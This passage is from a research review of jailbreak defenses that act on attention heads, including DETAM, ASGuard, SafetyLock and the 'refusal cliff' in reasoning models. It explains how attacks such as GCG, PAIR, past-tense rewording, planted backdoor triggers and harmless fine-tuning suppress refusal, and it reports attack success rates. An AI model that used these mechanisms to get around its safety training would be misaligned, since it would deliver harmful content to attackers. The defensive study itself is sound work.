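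where $s_{ti}$ is the ordinary attention score and *n* is the number of prompt tokens. The first factor is the total attention that the prompt would have received anyway. Sharpening therefore moves attention around within the prompt but doesn't take any from the part of the reply that the model has already written. A temperature of 1 leaves the model unchanged.

Lowering the temperature raises the ratio between any two tokens' weights to the power 1/*T*. At *T* = 0.5, a token with twice the weight of another gets four times its weight. Whether this helps depends on which token had the most weight to begin with. Suppose the request is a single token with an exponentiated score of 4, and three other tokens have exponentiated scores of 2 each. The request's share of the attention is 4/10, or 0.40. At *T* = 0.5 every exponentiated score is squared, and the share rises to 16/28, or 0.57. Now suppose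 there are only two other tokens, with exponentiated scores of 5 and 1. The request again starts with 0.40, but at *T* = 0.5 its share falls to 16/42, or 0.38. At *T* = 0.2 the request's share is 0.91 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

Lowering the temperature *T* can shift attention away from a long request even when the request starts with most of it. If ten request tokens have exponentiated scores of 1 each at *T* = 1 and a single jailbreak token has 5, the request receives 0.67 of the attention at *T* = 1 but 0.29 at *T* = 0.5.

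Hu and colleagues argue that when sharpening concentrates attention on the harmful request, the model detects the harm and refuses. They acknowledge that sharpening can instead concentrate attention on the jailbreak text, but argue that this can also defeat the attack, because the model may then miss the harmful intent and so fail to provide what the attacker wants.

The reply is reasonable, since a model can't answer a request it barely attends to. But it seems to conflict with the idea of attention slipping, in which less attention to the request helps the attacker. Both can be true only if jailbreaks work in a middle range, where the request gets enough attention for the model to understand it but too little to trigger refusal. Sharpening would then work by moving attention to the request above or below that range. More attention should produce refusals, while less should produce answers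 on some other subject. The judge in the main test only decided whether an answer was harmful, so the success rates don't show how often each outcome occurred.

For that test, Hu and colleagues collected jailbreaks that had already worked, using GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. The success rate without a defense was therefore 1.00. They compared Attention Sharpening with two defenses that alter the prompt. SmoothLLM makes 20 copies of the prompt with random character changes and combines the model's replies. Token Highlighter finds the tokens that most affect the model's willingness to agree and shrinks their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. The attack success rates were:

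| Model | Attention Sharpening | Token Highlighter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Attention Sharpening stopped about half of the jailbreaks overall, but nearly three quarters on Gemma and only a quarter on Mistral. It is hard to tell from the table which method is strongest, because the researchers tuned the other two defenses to match Sharpening's success rates as closely as possible. Even at the weakest setting they tried, SmoothLLM blocked the most attacks, though it lowered the quality of ordinary answers far more than the others did. Sharpening is faster because it needs no extra runs of the model, whereas SmoothLLM needs 20 and Token Highlighter has to calculate gradients.

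Some of the drop from 1.00 may not be due to the defense. The models chose words partly at random, so a jailbreak that worked once could fail on a second attempt. Unless the researchers reran every prompt without a defense, testing only jailbreaks that had already worked makes all three methods look somewhat better than they are. Sharpening also reduced success in a separate test without this selection, in which GCG optimized its suffixes against the sharpened model.

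Strengthening Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM raised the attention rate and lowered attack success. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two defenses work by restoring attention, even though nobody designed them to. However, both defenses damage the adversarial suffix, which would make it draw less attention and also make it less effective at getting the model to comply. For Attention Sharpening, the researchers report how temperature affects attack success and answer quality, but not how it affects the attention rate, which would be the most direct test of their explanation.

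### Boosting the request in selected heads

A defense that identifies which words make up the harmful request can avoid the risk of sharpening attention. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) locates those words and increases their attention weight, but only in heads that respond to jailbreaks. Changing fewer heads should do less damage to ordinary answers.

To find these heads, the researchers collect jailbreaks that the model resisted and jailbreaks that worked. For each head and each prompt they calculate the average attention per token on the request, $\bar{A}(R)$, and on the jailbreak text, $\bar{A}(J)$, and combine them into a score:

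$$S = \frac{\bar{A}(R) - \bar{A}(J)}{\bar{A}(R)}$$

If a head gives each request token a weight of 0.02 and each jailbreak token 0.01, *S* is 0.5. If the weights are the other way round, *S* is −1. Using averages per token keeps a long jailbreak from dominating the score merely because of its length. The researchers then subtract a head's mean score on successful attacks from its mean score on failed ones. A large positive difference means that the head focuses more on the request when the model refuses. DETAM selects the heads in which this difference exceeds a threshold. (One formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the researchers' analysis of the selected heads matches this description.)

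For each new prompt, DETAM first has a language model state the user's hidden intention in 20 tokens, without answering the request. It then marks the words in the prompt that match this statement. In one example, the user requests nested dreams in which characters plot against an "evil doctor", and DETAM marks the request for a social media campaign that shames overweight people. As the target model starts its reply, DETAM multiplies the selected heads' attention to the marked words by five, and normalization reduces the weight on everything else. It does this only for the first few output tokens, because refusals usually begin within the first five.

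The exact operation is unclear because the published formula multiplies a mask value that is normally zero, which would change nothing. The description suggests that the factor applies to exponentiated scores. In that case, the request's exponentiated score in the earlier example would rise from 4 to 20 while the others stayed at 5 and 1, and its share of attention would rise from 0.40 to 0.77. Unlike sharpening, this operation can only increase the share of the marked words.

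Li and colleagues tested DETAM on 100 harmful behaviors with five jailbreak methods, and on 200 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset built from strategies that real users have tried. The best of the other defenses in the main test was SafeDecoding, which steers the model's choice of words with the help of a copy that its operators have trained to refuse. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, the attack success rates were:

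| Defense | Llama-2-7B-Chat, five attacks | Llama-2-7B-Chat, WildJailbreak | Vicuna-13B, five attacks | Vicuna-13B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 18.5% | 81.8% | 76.5% |
| SafeDecoding | 1.8% | 12.0% | 11.8% | 35.0% |
| DETAM | 1.2% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |

DETAM nearly eliminated the five standard attacks without any training. It also cut the average success rate of three attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 63.3% to 2.6%. Its effect on WildJailbreak was much smaller, possibly because the harmful request is harder to separate from the rest of the prompt there. When GPT-4o judged the replies instead, WildJailbreak attacks on Vicuna succeeded 10.5% of the time against DETAM, slightly more often than the 8.5% against two defenses that add text to the prompt.

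Two further experiments support the link between attention and refusal. In one, the researchers gave the model the same jailbreaks after either "You are a helpful assistant" or "You are a safe assistant". The five most sensitive heads paid significantly less attention to the harmful request after the "helpful" instruction. The other experiment tested DETAM against backdoors, which are trigger phrases that an attacker plants during training to switch off refusal. With the trigger present, a poisoned Llama-2 model answered 100% of harmful requests. DETAM reduced this to 8%, close to the 5% that the model answered without the trigger, while two other defenses had no effect. A backdoor trigger works differently from a role-play or a GCG suffix, so this suggests that boosting attention to the request can work against more than one kind of jailbreak.

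The evidence that DETAM needs particular heads is less convincing. Li and colleagues took the heads they had selected in Llama-2 and applied DETAM to the same positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The success rate of one suffix attack fell from 96% to 4% with these heads and to 22% with randomly chosen ones. Boosting attention to the request in random heads therefore achieved 74 of the 92 percentage points of reduction. Boosting attention to randomly chosen words in the selected heads would show how much of the reduction comes from finding the request and how much from disturbing a fragile suffix.

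Chen, Wu and Hu ran a similar control on guard models and got a different result. They selected the 5% of heads that most consistently, across text lengths, gave each token of a harmful passage much more attention than each token of the harmless filler. Multiplying these heads' attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 and 8 raised the share of passages that the guards caught by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The effect grew with the size of the change, and the same change to an equal number of random heads brought no improvement, so this is better evidence that the choice of head matters. The effect was modest, however. Hiding the filler, leaving the guards only the harmful passage, raised the share by 22.5 points, from 47.8% to 70.2%.

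Their practical method applies a softmax temperature to the selected heads only. This addresses much of the weakness in Hu and colleagues' version, because the selected heads already favor harmful passages over filler, so sharpening them is likely to shift attention toward those passages. With settings that depended on text length, the method improved the average performance of six guard models over five benchmarks by 13%. Splitting the text into chunks and checking each separately improved it by 22%. Chunking reduces dilution without adjusting attention, but it prevents the guard from relating distant parts of a text to each other.

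### Shrinking the embeddings of influential tokens

A defense can weaken the tokens that make a jailbreak work, rather than add weight to the request. In *Unified defense for large language models against jailbreak and fine-tuning attacks*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) use this idea in a system for educational chatbots. They tested it on harmful requests involving schools and universities, such as how to overload a school's server to cancel an online exam.

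Yi and colleagues start by distinguishing recognizing harm from refusing. They compared the model's internal state at the last token of the user's instruction, which mainly reflects recognition, with its state at the last token of the whole prompt, which mainly reflects refusal. During successful ArtPrompt attacks, the state at the end of the instruction still resembled that of a harmful request, but during successful PAIR attacks it resembled that of a harmless one. They attribute this difference to attention slipping, because PAIR lengthens the prompt and ArtPrompt doesn't. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since the two attacks differ in other ways too and the researchers inferred the slipping from internal states instead of measuring attention.

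The defense borrows its first step from Token Highlighter. It calculates how probable the model finds an agreeable reply, *y*: "Sure, I'd like to help you with this." It then measures how sensitive that probability is to the embedding $x_i$ of each prompt token, and shrinks the most influential embeddings:

$$g_i = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \big\rVert_2, \qquad x_i' = \beta\, x_i \ \text{ for the tokens with the highest } g_i$$

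For Qwen3-8B, the system shrinks the top 20% of tokens to a tenth of their size. Those tokens then contribute less to later layers, and the researchers expect attention to return to the rest of the prompt.

The score $g_i$ is the length of the gradient, which shows how much a token matters but not in which direction. A role-play instruction can score highly because it makes agreement more likely, but so can a word such as "bomb" because it makes agreement less likely. Shrinking the role-play instruction should help the model recognize harm, but shrinking "bomb" could hide it. The method therefore depends on the tokens that promote agreement having the largest gradients.

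After this step, linear classifiers at several layers judge whether the prompt is harmful. The system runs flagged prompts through altered MLP weights trained to produce refusals. On Qwen3-8B, the full system reduced the average attack success rate from 75.97% to 11.17% across eight jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. It was weakest against Cipher, which disguises the request in code and still succeeded 36.22% of the time. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average fell from 66.71% to 17.67%, but simply adding the refusal direction did slightly better (14.92%). On a model built for education, the average fell from 77.59% to 35.59%.

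Restoring attention accounts for only part of the 65-point reduction in attack success on Qwen3-8B. Without the embedding step, attack success rose by at least 10%. If Yi and colleagues mean percentage points, the classifiers and altered weights account for most of the reduction. The model also answered 37.64% of the harmful requests when there was no jailbreak text to compete for attention. It had no refusal of those requests to restore, and the full system lowered this figure to 1.72% by adding new safeguards.

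### What each method must know

The methods differ in how much they need to find out about a prompt and about the model:

| Method | Must it identify tokens in each prompt? | Must it know which heads to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Sharpening | No | No |
| Head sharpening in *LongGuard* | No, only in the examples used to choose heads | Yes |
| Embedding shrinkage | Yes, from gradients | No |
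| DETAM | Yes, by asking for the user's intention | Yes |

Attention Sharpening is the easiest to deploy, but it doesn't distinguish the request from the attacker's text. DETAM uses the most information about each prompt and reports the largest reductions, although the evaluations used different attacks and models. DETAM's control with random heads and the *LongGuard* experiment that hid the filler suggest that locating the harmful text matters more than choosing the heads.

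A system that can find the harmful request could instead submit that request to the model on its own and check whether the model refuses, without changing attention. Li and colleagues compared DETAM with a defense of roughly this kind, BackTranslation, which infers the user's request from the model's reply and submits the inferred request to the model. Attacks succeeded against BackTranslation 18.8% of the time on Llama-2 and 22.0% on Vicuna, compared with 1.2% and 4.0% against DETAM. Changing attention also keeps the original prompt, so a harmless request doesn't lose its context. The step that locates the request only has to identify what the user wants, because the target model judges whether that is harmful.

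Locating the request takes time. Li and colleagues estimate that asking a model for the user's intention doubles the time DETAM needs, though a small separate model could reduce the added time. Yi and colleagues' system increased the time per output token by 41% to 54%.

Marking the right words can also be impossible, because some jailbreaks don't contain them. A coded request has no plain words to boost, and PAIR may spread a request across a whole story. Hu and colleagues included PAIR in their test of Attention Sharpening but measured attention slipping only for the other three attacks, in which the original request is easier to pick out.

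A newer system infers the request from what the model starts to write. In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that a jailbroken model's reply reveals what the attacker wanted, however elaborate the prompt. Their system, Sentinel, divides the prompt and the partial reply into short overlapping windows and looks for windows that match in meaning. It discards most of the other text and projects the model's activations for the text it keeps onto the refusal direction. If the projection is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless text, Sentinel stops the reply. On the HarmBench benchmark, it kept attack success below 5% for Mistral-7B and close to 3% for Llama-3-8B.

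Sentinel doesn't alter attention, and its method of finding the harmful request would be hard to combine with DETAM. That method needs part of a reply, whereas DETAM has to act on the first few tokens, before the model is committed to answering. A combined system would have to let the model begin replying, locate the request, and then restart the reply with attention to the request restored.

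## The case for correcting the heads that jailbreaks exploit

Restoring attention to the harmful request helps only if the jailbreak works by reducing that attention. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it does. The text that jailbreaks wrapped around a request drew the model's attention whether or not the model complied. However, switching off carefully selected heads made the model comply with fewer jailbreaks and left its behavior on harmless requests mostly unchanged.

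Results like this suggest that some heads make refusal less likely. If so, a developer can find those heads and scale down their output, or retrain the model so that they no longer prevent refusal. These heads differ from the adversarially compromised heads that Yin, Han and Li identified, which support refusal until a jailbreak suppresses them.

### Heads that push the model to answer

A model's tendency to continue text can conflict with its refusal training. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* studied this conflict with a simple attack that uses a phrase prompting the model to keep writing. The models usually refused harmful requests when the phrase was inside the user's message, but complied much more often when it came just after the message.

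To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran a prompt that the model refused, replaced one head's output with its output from the successful jailbreak, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then zeroed the most influential heads one at a time. Besides safety heads, they found what they call continuation heads, whose removal lowered attack success. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, multiplying the output of three continuation heads by five raised attack success on one set of requests from 16.0% to 64.2%. Doing the same to three safety heads instead lowered it to 4.4%.

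Their defense, Head Competition Steering, runs the model three times for each new token: unchanged, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. Each run gives a score *z* to every possible next token, and the defense combines them:

$$z_{\text{HCS}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}})$$

This favors tokens that the safety heads make more likely and disfavors those that the continuation heads make more likely. On two test sets, it cut attack success from 26% to 11% and from 58% to 10% for Llama-2, and from 36% to 9% and from 68% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. With random heads in place of the selected ones, attack success never fell by more than six percentage points. A copy of the model trained to imitate the steered outputs did about as well and needed only one run per token. The researchers limited replies to 32 tokens, though, so the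 judge scored only the start of each reply.

A related conflict appears when a prompt requires a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that this instruction suppresses refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the heads that drive the choice of letter raised the estimated probability of refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed little. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B. These heads appear to work against refusal, but switching them off restored only a little of it.

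### Repairing one known weakness

Many models refuse to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail but answer if the user asks how people made them in the past. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to fix this weakness in four open models without damaging their other abilities. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 harmful requests in the past tense, 20 times each. GPT-4.1 rated the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack.

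To find the heads involved, they used circuit analysis, which looks for the connections between a model's components that matter most for some behavior. They built one set of circuits from requests that the model refused in the present tense but answered in the past tense, and another from requests that it refused in both. For each connection from a component *u* to a later component *v*, they calculated

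$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{input}_v}\bigg|_{z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of *u* in the past-tense and present-tense runs, and *L* measures the change in the model's predictions. The gradient shows how strongly *L* responds to the input to *v*. The researchers averaged it over 100 steps between the two runs because the gradient at a single point can be misleading.

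They then kept the heads that appeared only in the circuits of successful attacks. This left 11 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and between seven and ten heads in each of the other models. Zhou and colleagues' search for safety heads rarely found these heads when Park and colleagues applied it to Llama, so a general search can miss the heads behind a particular attack.

A weakness of the comparison between circuits is that the runs for successful attacks included the model's harmful answer, while the runs for failed attacks included only refusals. Some of the selected heads may therefore help write compliant answers in general, rather than respond to the past tense.

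Switching off the selected heads lowered attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with one or two points for random heads. Park and colleagues then tried a finer adjustment. A head's output *h* is a list of numbers, and they multiplied each number by its own learned factor:

$$h' = h \odot s$$

If the output is (2, −1, 4) and the factors are (0.5, 1, 0), the result is (1, −1, 0). Training adjusts only the factors, to make the model more likely to refuse the harmful requests. After training, a developer can multiply the factors into the head's output matrix, so they don't slow the model down.

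The last step, preventative fine-tuning, makes the change part of the model's own weights. The researchers attach a stronger version of the factors, freeze it, and fine-tune the model on refusals of past-tense requests. Then they remove the factors. They argue that while the vulnerable heads are turned down, training has to build refusal on other parts of the model, and that the model keeps this new route afterwards. The attack success rates were:

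| Model | Unchanged | Heads switched off | Learned factors only | Full ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 41% | 37% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 34% | 26% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 22% | 17% | 9% |

In every model, ASGuard's learned factors worked better than switching the heads off. By contrast, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* found that multiplying a head's whole output by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects. ASGuard's scaling probably works because it learns a separate factor for each number in the output.

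Ordinary fine-tuning can lower attack success further than ASGuard does. When refusals made up 30% of the training examples, fine-tuning cut attack success to 3% on Llama and 0% on Qwen and Gemma. The argument for ASGuard is that it refused fewer harmless requests. However, ASGuard's results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used past-tense versions of the same 100 requests to find the heads, fit the factors and test the models.

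The most informative control repeats the whole procedure on ten Llama heads from outside the circuits. Learned factors on these heads cut attack success from 42% to 25%, and preventative fine-tuning cut it to 5%, lower than ASGuard's 8%. However, the resulting model refused 89.0% of harmless but risky-sounding prompts, compared with 66.8% for ASGuard. Choosing the right heads therefore reduced needless refusals but wasn't necessary for stopping the attack. Needless refusals may have fallen because factors on the right heads produce more of the refusal during fine-tuning, which leaves the model's weights with less to learn.

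### What the tense heads encode

Park and colleagues believe that the selected heads detect the past tense and cause the model to treat the request as a historical question, so that refusal never starts. To test this, they trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish past-tense from present-tense prompts. The two best heads in Llama reached 76.56% and 73.44% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the other heads did worse than chance.

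A few of the heads evidently carry information about tense. The probes don't show that this information affects whether the model refuses, and since tense is a basic feature of a sentence, probes on many other heads might detect it too. Adjusting only the heads that respond most to tense worked less well than adjusting the whole set, so the set must contribute something besides detecting tense.

The researchers rebuilt the circuits after the repair, and 10 of the 11 heads no longer appeared. They also report that one head's accuracy at distinguishing tense rose from 71.88% to 73.44%, and interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning sharpened its function. Those figures correspond to 46 and 47 correct answers out of 64, so the improvement may reflect a single prompt.

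### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so refusal can fail at more points. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked the tendency to refuse from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. They trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the final token before the answer, using harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. The probe outputs a probability of refusal, which they call the refusal score, and was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

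In poorly aligned models, including 7B and 8B models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the score rose and leveled off about as high as in better-aligned models. It then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

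The high score during the reasoning is weaker evidence about the model's tendency to refuse than the low score at the end. The probe was trained only on final tokens, from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. In the middle of the reasoning, it may therefore be detecting a harmful subject rather than a tendency to refuse.

The closing tokens are always the same, so information about a particular request can reach them only through attention heads. To find the heads that cause the drop, Yin, Leong and colleagues took each head's output *o* at the cliff, calculated what it adds to the residual stream, and applied the probe's weights *w* and constant *b*:

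$$s = w^\top W_O\, o + b$$

A lower result means the head pushes more toward answering. The result measures a head's direct effect on the probe but not how its output affects later layers. Most heads had little effect, but a small number, mainly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads.

They then set the outputs of the strongest suppression heads to zero and rescaled the result to keep the model stable. They measured attack success after removing either 1% of heads (about 10 in the 8B model) or 3% (about 31). Removing more could make the model's output collapse. At 3%, attack success fell below 10%. The unmodified 7B and 8B models gave harmful answers to about 32% of plain harmful requests. The researchers do not describe a test with random heads, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on removing these particular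 heads.

They also doubt that ablation is a good enough remedy. A single activation carries information for many tasks, so removing a head's output can harm unrelated abilities. Models can partly compensate for missing components, and existing tools for running models don't readily support changes to individual heads.

The remedy they propose, Cliff-as-a-Judge, uses the cliff to choose training data. For each of 40,000 safety-training examples, it subtracts the refusal score at the end of the reasoning from the highest score reached during it. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on the 700 examples with the largest drops. They compared this with training on all the examples and on about 5,600 that a language model selected. The attack success rates were:

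| Training examples | Plain requests, 8B | Plain requests, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a language model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 chosen by the cliff | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

The 700 examples produced most of the benefit of the full set, but the researchers would need to compare them with 700 random examples to show that the cliff is a good way to choose them. A small dataset chosen another way can also work well. In *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), training the same 8B model on 1,000 examples from the STAR-1 dataset cut attack success on plain harmful requests from 37.3% to 0.3%.

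### Where reasoning models lose refusal

Yang and colleagues also locate the failure at the start of the reasoning. They compared the DeepSeek-derived reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families by projecting the activations of both onto refusal directions derived from the chat models' safety heads. The projections were fairly similar while the models processed a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning models' tendency to refuse dropped sharply in the 8B and 14B models and much less in the 7B model. Forcing the reasoning to begin with the word "Safety" cut attack success from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model.

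The ablation results are compatible with either location because the operation, as Yin, Leong and colleagues describe it, scales a head's output at every token. Removing the suppression heads could therefore have strengthened refusal at the start of the reasoning as well as at the end. Scaling the heads only at the closing tokens would test the cliff explanation better.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, also found that the outcome is largely settled early. In four reasoning models, a probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. Regenerating everything after the first fifth of the reasoning seldom changed the result. But two of the four models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, belong to families that Yin, Leong and colleagues describe as having little or no cliff, so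 refusal may fail at different points in different models.

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu et al., 2026) reports that certain heads enable refusal by diverging from the chain-of-thought tokens.

### Transfer to other jailbreaks

A repair aimed at one known jailbreak may not stop an unknown one. In Llama, Park and colleagues found four vulnerable heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak, an attack that restates requests in formal logic. Only one of the GCG heads was among the 11 tense heads, and neither LogiBreak head was. If each attack exploits different heads, a developer has to discover an attack before repairing the heads it exploits.

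Even so, the Llama model repaired only against the past-tense attack became much more resistant to the other two. GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and LogiBreak's from 30% to 15%. Separate repairs using each attack's own heads did hardly any better, with success rates of 1% and 13%.

The transfer is good news for the defense but weakens the explanation behind it. Since the three sets of heads barely overlap, the transfer probably comes mostly from fine-tuning that made the model refuse more in general. Testing the model repaired through random heads on GCG and LogiBreak would show whether choosing the tense heads contributed anything.

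Repairs that target a more general mechanism might transfer better to other attacks, but the evidence is limited. Head Competition Steering is meant to counter a model's tendency to continue text, which many jailbreaks may exploit. It was tested only on the kind of attack used to find the heads, not on adversarial suffixes, role-play or multi-turn attacks. Cliff-as-a-Judge reduced attack success on WildJailbreak, but its training examples came from the same dataset.

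Yang and colleagues tested their defense, SafeToken, on unfamiliar attacks. It inserts a learned token where the reasoning begins and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For the 8B model, it cut attack success on plain harmful requests from 37.3% to 2.2%, but GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time (down from 62.0%) and WildJailbreak 23.2% (down from 50.8%). They suggest that strong jailbreaks may prevent the model from recognizing the harm. If so, correcting the later step, where recognition should lead to refusal, would help little.

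## The case for protecting safety heads through training

The repairs described so far assume that a model's weights stay as its developer left them. But companies and hobbyists fine-tune chat models on their own data, which can undo refusal training. Some researchers therefore try to keep the safety mechanism working in the fine-tuned copies. Others try to end the model's reliance on a few heads by training it to refuse with many combinations of heads.

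### How fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make the new training examples more probable. That objective does not reward refusal, so it does not penalize a change that fits the new data but weakens refusal.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training. In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 50,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. They then tested the model on 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 gave 54% of its answers the worst possible score for harm. In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that refusal weakens faster when the new data resembles the data from the original safety training.

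Training on school mathematics can have the same effect. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems with worked solutions, and the share of harmful requests the models answered rose by about five percentage points on average. As a control, the researchers kept the problems' stories but replaced the mathematical questions with ones a model could answer by copying a phrase. This version caused almost no change on average, so they attribute the increase to training on reasoning. But in Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, the copying version raised the share by 7 and 13 points, compared with 11 and 17 for the mathematics. Most of the damage to those two models seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind.

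### SafetyLock

SafetyLock, which Zhu and colleagues published in October 2024, takes information about safety from the original model and adds it to fine-tuned copies. It assumes that fine-tuning changes how a model behaves but has little effect on how its heads represent safe and unsafe text. If so, a developer can study the original model once and apply the result to thousands of copies.

The researchers start with questions that each have a safe and an unsafe response. They run the responses through the original model, record every head's output, and train a logistic regression on each head to tell the two kinds of response apart. They keep the heads whose classifiers are most accurate on held-out examples: 24 heads in Llama-3-8B and 48 in Llama-3-70B. For each selected head *h*, they average the difference between its outputs on the safe and unsafe responses over *N* pairs and the last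 *r* tokens of each response:

$$\theta_h = \frac{1}{Nr}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\big(o_h^{\text{safe},i,j} - o_h^{\text{unsafe},i,j}\big)$$

In a fine-tuned copy, SafetyLock adds this direction to the head's output before the output matrix. It scales each number in the direction by a standard deviation $\sigma_h$, which measures how much activations vary along that dimension, and by an overall strength $\alpha$:

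$$o_h' = o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h \odot \theta_h$$

A direction of (0.5, −0.2), standard deviations of (2, 1) and a strength of 3 add (3, −0.6) to the head's output. The addition is the same for every prompt, so a developer can compute it once and store it in the layer's bias, a constant added at every token. Extracting the directions took 2 to 10 minutes, and applying them to a copy took less than a hundredth of a second.

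Zhu and colleagues tested SafetyLock after fine-tuning on openly harmful conversations, on ten examples that change the model's identity without containing anything openly harmful, and on Alpaca. The shares of the 330 requests that received the worst harm score, without and with SafetyLock, were:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-Large-2 (123B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 70.0% → 3.3% | 45.8% → 3.6% | 85.5% → 1.5% |
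| Identity change | 53.3% → 1.2% | 15.6% → 5.6% | 92.1% → 0% |
| Alpaca | 54.2% → 0.03% | 30.6% → 5.2% | 49.1% → 5.2% |

The 0.03% must be a misprint, because one answer in 330 is 0.3%. Even so, the reductions are large and hold across models of very different sizes. SafetyLock also helped when an attacker combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt. On a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GCG's success rate fell from 74% to 10% and PAIR's from 70% to 14%.

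SafetyLock's main advantage over retraining is that it takes less time and computing power. Fine-tuning the damaged Llama-3-8B again on a mixture that included safety data lowered its average harm score to 1.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, and preference optimization lowered it to 1.04, the same as SafetyLock. But fine-tuning took about 13 minutes for each copy, preference optimization took about two hours, and both needed a powerful GPU.

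It is less clear that SafetyLock repairs the heads it changes. To show that the directions transfer, Zhu and colleagues focus on one head in layer 31 of Llama-3-8B, whose activations barely changed during fine-tuning. If the other selected heads changed as little, fine-tuning damaged refusal elsewhere in the model, and SafetyLock compensates by strengthening the output of undamaged heads.

The choice of heads may also matter less than it seems. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that probes on more than half of the heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. High probe accuracy is therefore a weak reason to single out 24 heads. Zhu and colleagues' main experiments compare SafetyLock with other defenses, but comparing it with the same intervention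 on random heads would be a better test of the selection.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) later proposed applying the idea without selecting heads, by writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weight matrices. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this approach in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples and found that writing the original refusal direction back into its activations restored little refusal. SafetyLock uses a separate direction for each of many heads, so it may succeed where a single direction fails.

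Newer evaluations don't settle how SafetyLock compares with its successors. For example, *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with six other defenses, all of which act during fine-tuning, but not with SafetyLock.

### Why a frozen head can still fail

A more direct protection would be to freeze the safety heads during fine-tuning or penalize changes to them. Few researchers have tested this. Yin and colleagues suggest "fine-tuning protection" for safety-aligned heads as future work, but they didn't try it. In the main experiments on freezing, researchers froze neurons or whole layers instead of heads.

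Freezing safety heads is probably not enough. It fixes each head's query, key, value and output matrices, but fine-tuning can still change the earlier layers, and so change the residual stream that the head reads. Suppose a model refuses a request if a safety head writes a value of at least 1, and answers otherwise. The head multiplies its input by a frozen weight of 1. A harmful request gives it an input of 2, so it writes 2 and the model refuses. If fine-tuning changes the earlier layers so that the same request gives an input of 0.2, the head writes 0.2 and the model answers, even though the head's weight is still 1.

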